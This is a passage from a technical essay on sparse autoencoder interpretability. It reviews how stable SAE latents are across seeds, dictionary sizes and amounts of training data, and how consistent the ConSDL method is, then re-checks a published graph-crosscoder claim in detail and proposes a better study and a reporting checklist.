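| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 33,000 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a similar decoder direction | about 75% |
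| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 768 to 98,304 | Share with a similar decoder direction in an SAE of the same size | 94% |

Leask and colleagues used SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 SAEs agreed more across training runs than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite. Agreement therefore depends on the training settings as well as the SAE design, so an agreement figure means little without those details.

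SAEs can also learn matching features because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly due to that.

### Why a latent may not return

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings much more often (39% against 11%). Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio that roughly offset the difference in activity.

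Longer training did not eliminate unstable latents. Their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Many unstable latents seem to be different descriptions of the same part of activation space. Suppose some feature of the text varies around a circle in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart, combined with non-negative strengths, can reconstruct every point in that plane. One run might choose directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might choose 60, 180 and 300. Both runs describe the plane equally well, but their nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and every latent fails the threshold.

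Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by comparing the subspaces that unstable latents occupy. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents captured other runs' unstable latents almost as well as that run's own. In artificial data with 100 features, they placed 20 in a shared plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. Latents for the 80 returned almost every time, while those for the 20 returned in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to produce unstable latents, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that crowding explains all of them.

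Excess capacity can have a similar effect. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The average similarity to the planted features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run could use its spare latents differently. SAEs can therefore find nearly all the features even when agreement over the whole dictionary is low.

Agreement between training runs detects one failure that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had good descriptions, but the share of stable latents collapsed.

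### Changing the dictionary size

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with two tests. The first, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The latent can then replace the related latents in the smaller SAE.

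One study found that small SAEs are incomplete. It trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 mostly improved its reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents relative to the one with 768, and adding them reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.3.

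For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues set the similarity threshold lower, at 0.4, because latents above it already tended to duplicate information. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, some latents may therefore count as missing in one language model but present in another.

The second experiment tests whether latents can be broken into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, the one that split "Einstein" in the earlier example, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each direction. The "Rugby" latent, for example, split into latents for sports activities, words starting with "R" and references to Ireland, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE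 with 3,072 latents, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones represent separately.

Leask and colleagues conclude from these results that no single dictionary size yields unique, complete and indivisible ("canonical") units, because small dictionaries are incomplete and many latents in large ones are divisible. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

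The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their latents can be divided into smaller parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of a typical latent remains unexplained. A sparse description of the "rugby" direction also doesn't show that the language model builds it from those parts. But the two tests together are strong evidence against treating any one SAE as a complete list of features, even if SAEs of that size agree almost perfectly with one another.

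### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on activations from Gemma 2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. They ran the SAEBench tests and counted matching latents using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

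Reconstruction was close to that of the reference even with little data. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the loss recovered was on average 0.007 below the reference with 5 million tokens and 0.002 below it with 50 million. Probing, RAVEL and description scores did not improve consistently with more data. The share of matching latents, by contrast, kept rising:

| SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
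|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, Gemma 2-2B | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, Gemma 2-2B | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK, Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| BatchTopK, Pythia-160M | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

An SAE can therefore score nearly as well as the reference while sharing few of its latents, so good SAEBench scores are not evidence that a particular latent would return if the training were repeated. But how low 28.9% is depends on the share of latents that two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds would have in common. If that share were 40%, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens would already have most of the latents that return between such runs.

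Ghosh and colleagues also report a weaker measure, the share of latents for which the encoder and decoder comparisons give the same partner, however low the similarity. For BatchTopK on Gemma, this was already 67% with 5 million tokens. They take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early, but their examples suggest that the two SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. With at least 16,384 latents, that would almost never happen by chance, but it would be common if the starting weights were the same. In one of these pairs, both latents are number 2,782, yet their similarity is below 0.2 and their descriptions differ, so they may have little in common beyond their starting weights.

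### Sparse coding instead of an encoder

An ordinary SAE calculates a code in a single pass through its encoder, and the result is often not the best code for its own dictionary. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on these imperfect codes makes dictionaries differ between runs. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For every activation x, it searches for the non-negative code z that minimises

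½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁

It then recalculates the strengths of the active latents without the penalty, which removes shrinkage, and updates the dictionary. An extra loss term pushes apart the directions of latents that are active together and too similar.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each model, giving 36 configurations, and trained each one from three seeds. ConSDL's average agreement between seeds was 0.84 for decoder directions and 0.78 for the strengths of matched latents. These figures are 18% and 36% above the average of the other designs, but only 2% and 13% above the best competitor on each measure. The Matching Pursuit SAE came close to ConSDL on directions but did much worse on strengths, so the two measures can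 disagree.

With this method, training the largest Pythia dictionary took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

ConSDL latents agreed more between seeds but still changed with dictionary size. In Pythia, a ConSDL latent for plants in the smallest dictionary corresponded to several latents in the largest, which covered species, cultivation and flowers. An ordinary ReLU SAE kept nearly the same plant latent at both sizes.

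### Agreement without correctness

Choi and colleagues also used artificial data to test whether agreement between runs indicates correctness. Across methods and 16 kinds of data, agreement correlated with recovery of the planted features at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. This supports using agreement as a rough guide to correctness. However, the correlation combines easy and hard data, and most methods have both lower agreement and lower recovery on hard data, so it doesn't show that the more consistent of two methods is the more accurate one on the same data.

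L1 SAEs suggest that features can be stable without being correct. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, only 0.3% of the L1 SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 10% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. On SynthSAEBench, however, the standard L1 SAE recovered the planted features less well than BatchTopK. The comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different data. Still, an L1 penalty could well lead every run to the same wrong directions, as in the earlier "blue square" example.

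Duplicate latents can also raise agreement between runs. Suppose two runs each learn 100 latents, of which 60 match perfectly and the other 40 have a similarity of 0.3, for an average of 0.72. If both runs replace 20 of those 40 with copies of the same matched latents, the average rises to 0.86, although each dictionary now contains fewer different features. Something similar happened when Choi and colleagues removed the term that pushes similar latents apart. On an image model, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with one in the full method. The advantage disappeared after they removed the duplicates.

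A strong enough prior can make SAEs agree by itself. For example, two SAEs whose decoders stay frozen at the same random directions agree perfectly but have learned no directions. A structured prior can have a milder effect of the same kind. Gerasimov and colleagues tested HierarchicalTopK, which requires one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. It reduced the share of unstable latents from 10% to 3%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. The constraint made the dictionary more repeatable, but the experiment can't show whether the dictionary also became more accurate.

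A structured prior therefore needs to pass a stricter test than higher agreement:

- **Independent starts.** The runs should differ in their starting weights and in any random part of the prior, such as an initial tree. If every run uses the same fixed graph, agreement about which latents belong together is built in.
- **A fair baseline.** The SAE without the prior should have the same size and L0, and the comparison should include explained variance, duplicates and dead latents.
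- **A wrong prior.** If agreement rises just as much with the random tree described earlier, kept identical in every run, the improvement comes from having a constraint and not from having the right one.
- **Agreement on the structure itself.** If "dog" is the parent of "labrador" in one run, their counterparts should be parent and child in the next.

The last comparison should include only links where both latents have a counterpart. If 42% of latents return, as in Pythia-160M, and parents and children return independently, only about 18% of links meet that condition. The researcher can then compare how often those links and shuffled links reappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. A tree that returned in every run and beat the wrong-tree control would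 be better supported, but another tree could still describe the same activations equally well.

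## A worked check of one published claim

In their July 2025 blog post *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, Li, Panteleev and colleagues concluded that the graph-regularised crosscoder "demonstrably aligns latent geometry with the external sentence graph". The numbers in their tables are detailed enough to check this claim, and they don't support it.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues trained three crosscoders on GPT-2's activations for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All three minimise the reconstruction error but add different penalties:

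- The plain crosscoder has an L1 penalty.
- The isotropic crosscoder has a KL penalty with a standard normal prior.
- The graph crosscoder has a penalty on differences between connected codes instead of an L1 penalty.

The researchers built the graph by using the text-embedding model E5 to find each sentence's 256 nearest neighbours. They used the same kind of graph as the "ground truth" for testing whether sentences with similar meanings had similar codes. The table gives their results, with explained variance written as R².

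| | Plain | Isotropic | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.940 | 0.687 | 0.935 |
| "Dead" latents | 92.8% | 13.2% | 84.7% |
| Activation frequency, mean | 7.2% | 86.8% | 15.3% |
| Activation frequency, median | 0.9% | 87.5% | 5.4% |
| Precision@64 | 0.01289 | – | 0.01340 |
| Precision@128 | 0.02350 | – | 0.02355 |
| Precision@256 | 0.05469 | – | 0.05284 |
| NDCG@64 | 0.213 | – | 0.209 |
| NDCG@128 | 0.180 | – | 0.177 |
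| NDCG@256 | 0.148 | – | 0.146 |

Precision@k and NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) come from research on search engines. For each sentence, the researcher ranks the other sentences by the similarity of their codes and looks at the first k:

Precision@k = (true neighbours among the first k) / k

NDCG@k = DCG / IDCG, where DCG = Σ yᵣ / log₂(1 + r)

The sum runs over the ranks r from 1 to k. In the simplest version, yᵣ is 1 if the sentence at rank r is a true neighbour and 0 if not. IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ranking. Suppose k is 3, a sentence has at least three true neighbours, and only the first and third places in the ranking hold true neighbours. Precision@3 is then 0.67, and NDCG@3 is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.70. If the true neighbours are in second and third place instead, precision stays the same but NDCG falls to 0.53.

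An NDCG value means little without the score of a random ranking for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that NDCG computed over the whole ranking, rather than only the first k places, approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows. NDCG can still show which of two substantially different methods is better.

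### Testing against the training target

The main flaw in the design is that the graph crosscoder was trained to match the same kind of graph used to test it. Suppose two connected sentences have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a squared distance of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0. Training can lower the graph penalty by moving the codes to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). This reduces the squared distance to 0.5 and raises the similarity to 0.6, whether both sentences are about dogs or one is about soup. Training on random links would bring the codes of linked sentences closer together in the same way.

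*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes the general problem as circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to set up a test and to carry it out. The usual remedy it gives is to use different data for the two steps. New sentences alone would not be enough here, because E5 would still determine which sentences count as neighbours.

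*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that using the same information twice does not always invalidate a test. E5 neighbours among new sentences would be a fair test of whether the crosscoder had learned to imitate E5 in general, but they can't show that GPT-2 organises sentences this way.

The circular test favours the graph crosscoder, yet the plain one did better on four of the six neighbour scores. The penalty may rarely have applied, since Li and colleagues say they didn't use the graph to choose training batches. If the graph covered 100,000 sentences and each batch contained 64 at random, a sentence would have on average only 63 × 256 / 100,000 ≈ 0.16 neighbours in its batch. If the graph instead connected latents, as the printed loss suggests, the penalty would apply in every batch, but it wouldn't push neighbouring sentences towards similar codes.

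### A score that looks like chance

Precision rises with k in both crosscoders, which is odd. The closest neighbours should be the easiest to find, so an informative ranking normally loses precision as k grows. A random ranking has the same expected precision at every k if the list of true neighbours is fixed. The most likely explanation is that the list of true neighbours was also cut to the nearest k. Then a random ranking of N sentences has an expected precision of k/N, which doubles when k doubles.

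The published scores follow this pattern closely, with all six between 0.00018 and 0.00022 when divided by k. For a pool of 5,000 sentences, a random ranking would score 0.0128, 0.0256 and 0.0512, and the plain crosscoder scored 0.0129, 0.0235 and 0.0547. The post doesn't give the size of the pool. If the pool had 50,000 sentences, the scores would be about ten times the chance level. But an informative ranking's advantage over chance should then shrink as k grows, and it doesn't. The results don't prove that the rankings are random, but they give no good reason to think they aren't.

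The NDCG scores don't fit the precision scores. A Precision@64 of 0.0129 means that a sentence's first 64 places contain 0.82 true neighbours on average. Each neighbour adds at most 1 to the DCG, so the average DCG would be at most 0.82. The best possible DCG with 64 equally relevant neighbours is about 15.3, which limits NDCG@64 to 0.054. The published value is 0.213. The calculation must therefore have used unequal relevance scores or a different normalisation. Without knowing which, a reader can't work out the chance level for NDCG.

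The most useful missing comparison is with GPT-2's own activations. If the nearest neighbours in the raw activations matched E5's much better than those in the codes did, the crosscoders would have lost information. If they matched just as poorly, the activations might have contained little for a crosscoder to find.

### One result for each crosscoder

At k = 64, the graph crosscoder found 0.86 true neighbours per sentence and the plain one found 0.82, a difference of one neighbour for every 31 sentences. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph preserves local neighbourhoods. At k = 256, the plain crosscoder found more, 14.0 to 13.5, a gap more than ten times as large. They attribute the plain crosscoder's lead in NDCG to the graph's asymmetry, since one sentence can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. But they scored both crosscoders against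 the same graph, and they don't consider whether its asymmetry also affects the result in their favour.

The post gives one number per crosscoder and no spread between training runs. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against inflating the unit of analysis, which is the smallest thing researchers can assign independently. For a claim about a training method, that unit is a training run. Testing on thousands of sentences makes the scores of these crosscoders more precise, but it can't show how the scores would change with another seed.

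Under the formula for the smallest reliable difference, with five runs per crosscoder, the gap of 0.0005 in Precision@64 would be reliable only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.00035, or 3% of the score.

### Latents that are probably not dead

Li and colleagues define dead latents as those that never fire, but they treat the high percentages in the table as a sign of sparsity. If 92.8% of latents really never fired, the dictionary would be mostly wasted.

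The table suggests that the label is wrong. If most latents never fired, the median activation frequency would be zero, but it is 0.9% for the plain crosscoder and 5.4% for the graph crosscoder. In every column, the percentage of "dead" latents and the mean activation frequency add up to 100%. The "dead" percentage therefore appears to be the share of zeros in the codes, which measures sparsity. The number of latents that never fire remains unknown.

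On this reading, the graph crosscoder activated about twice as many latents per input as the plain one (15.3% against 7.2%) and still reconstructed slightly less well. This weakens the claim that a graph penalty can replace L1. To show that the graph penalty caused any of the sparsity, the experiment would also need a crosscoder with no penalty.

The isotropic crosscoder's poor result is also hard to interpret. Its prior doesn't make codes sparse, so unsurprisingly 87% of the latents were active. Li and colleagues recommend trying several penalty weights but report only one result per crosscoder, so the weight may have been too high. They blame the prior's lack of structure, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

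### What the numbers support

In one run, a crosscoder with a graph penalty reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as one with an L1 penalty, though it had more active latents. The results don't show that the graph improved the match with E5's neighbours. Even a clear improvement would not have shown whether GPT-2 uses this structure, because the experiment did not test how changing latents affects GPT-2's predictions.

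These are reasons to reject the conclusion as stated, but not to reject graph priors. The checks are possible only because Li and colleagues published their unfavourable results as well as their favourable ones. They also listed better graphs and batches as next steps, and asked readers to look for errors caused by a wrong graph or the choice of batches. A month later, the same team published a negative result on its own variational SAEs (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2025).

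### A study that could settle the claim

A better study would first decide whether the graph connects sentences or latents. For a graph over sentences, each batch should include connected sentences so that the penalty has something to act on. All crosscoders should have the same dictionary size and the same L0. The study would train each of these with five seeds:

- a crosscoder without a graph;
- a crosscoder with the E5 graph;
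- a crosscoder with a shuffled graph;
- the three frozen controls of Korznikov and colleagues, adapted to crosscoders and trained with the E5 graph.

The shuffled graph should give every sentence as many neighbours as before. To make one, the researcher repeatedly picks two links, such as A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B. This removes the meaning of the links but keeps the strength of the constraint. Each seed should have its own shuffled graph.

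The frozen encoder is the most important of the frozen controls here, because neighbour scores depend on the codes, not the decoder. A random encoder could score quite well, since random projections roughly preserve distances. In a related check, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that probing with five latents gave an accuracy of 0.74 for an SAE with random weights and a matched L0, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE.

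The main test would use a taxonomy that was not used in training. WordNet, for example, could categorise the main noun in each sentence. Two sentences would count as neighbours if their main nouns were different but belonged to the same category, such as "dog" and "cat". Requiring different nouns prevents a crosscoder from succeeding by matching words. The researchers should choose all settings using some categories and report results on others.

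They should also decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example a lead of 0.05 in Precision@64 over the shuffled graph. A pilot would show whether five seeds are enough to detect it. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.05, differences below about 0.07 could still be noise, and the study would need more runs.

The last part is an intervention. SAEBench's version of RAVEL has no dataset for GPT-2, so the researchers would have to build their own test. They could find the latents that best distinguish sentences about animals from sentences about vehicles, swap those latents' values between two stories, and check whether GPT-2 gives animal words more probability. They would compare the results with those from random edits of the same size and from edits using the plain crosscoder's latents.

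Yeon, Cinus and colleagues later judged a graph prior by the model's behaviour in this way. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, they smoothed an SAE's decoder directions over a graph of neurons that are active together, then steered a language model with these directions and reported better selective refusal. That result doesn't depend on recovering the graph used in training.

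| Outcome of the proposed study | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The E5 graph beats both the shuffled graph and no graph on the taxonomy, and the edits work | The graph helps the crosscoder find categories that affect GPT-2's predictions |
| The E5 graph wins on the taxonomy, but the edits have no specific effect | The codes contain the categories, but there is no evidence that GPT-2 uses these latents |
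| The E5 graph wins only on E5 neighbours | The crosscoder has learned to imitate E5 |
| The E5 and shuffled graphs beat no graph equally | The constraint helps, whatever the links mean |
| The frozen encoder does as well as the trained one | The score reflects GPT-2's activations, not what the crosscoder learned |
| The E5 graph has no reliable lead | The graph probably doesn't help enough to matter, but only if the margin of error rules out the difference chosen beforehand |

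### A reporting list

Each item below would have prevented or answered a question about the graph crosscoder. A paper that claims a structured prior has found real features should report:

1. **The claim.** Whether the latents are supposed to return in new runs, match categories, form a hierarchy, affect the model's output or be the model's own units.
2. **The method as run.** The exact loss, the layers it reads and reconstructs, and what the nodes and links of any graph stand for.
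3. **The settings.** Dictionary size, training tokens, batch construction, every penalty weight tried and how the final one was chosen.
4. **The basics.** Explained variance, L0 and dead latents, with the number of tokens over which a latent had to stay inactive to count as dead.
5. **What is built in.** The properties that the prior would produce even on random data.
6. **The labels.** Where they came from, and whether they or the model that made them also influenced training.
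7. **The chance level.** The number of candidates, the number of correct answers for each example and the score of a random ranking.
8. **The baselines.** The same scores for the raw activations, an unpenalised version, a deliberately wrong prior and the frozen controls.
9. **The runs.** The number of seeds, the spread between them and the share of latents that return.
10. **The comparisons.** The smallest difference that would count, chosen in advance, and all results, including unfavourable ones.
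11. **The interventions.** The intended effect, side effects and results for random edits of the same size, or a plain statement that there was no causal test.
12. **The materials.** Code, trained weights, graphs and the data split, so that others can repeat the check.
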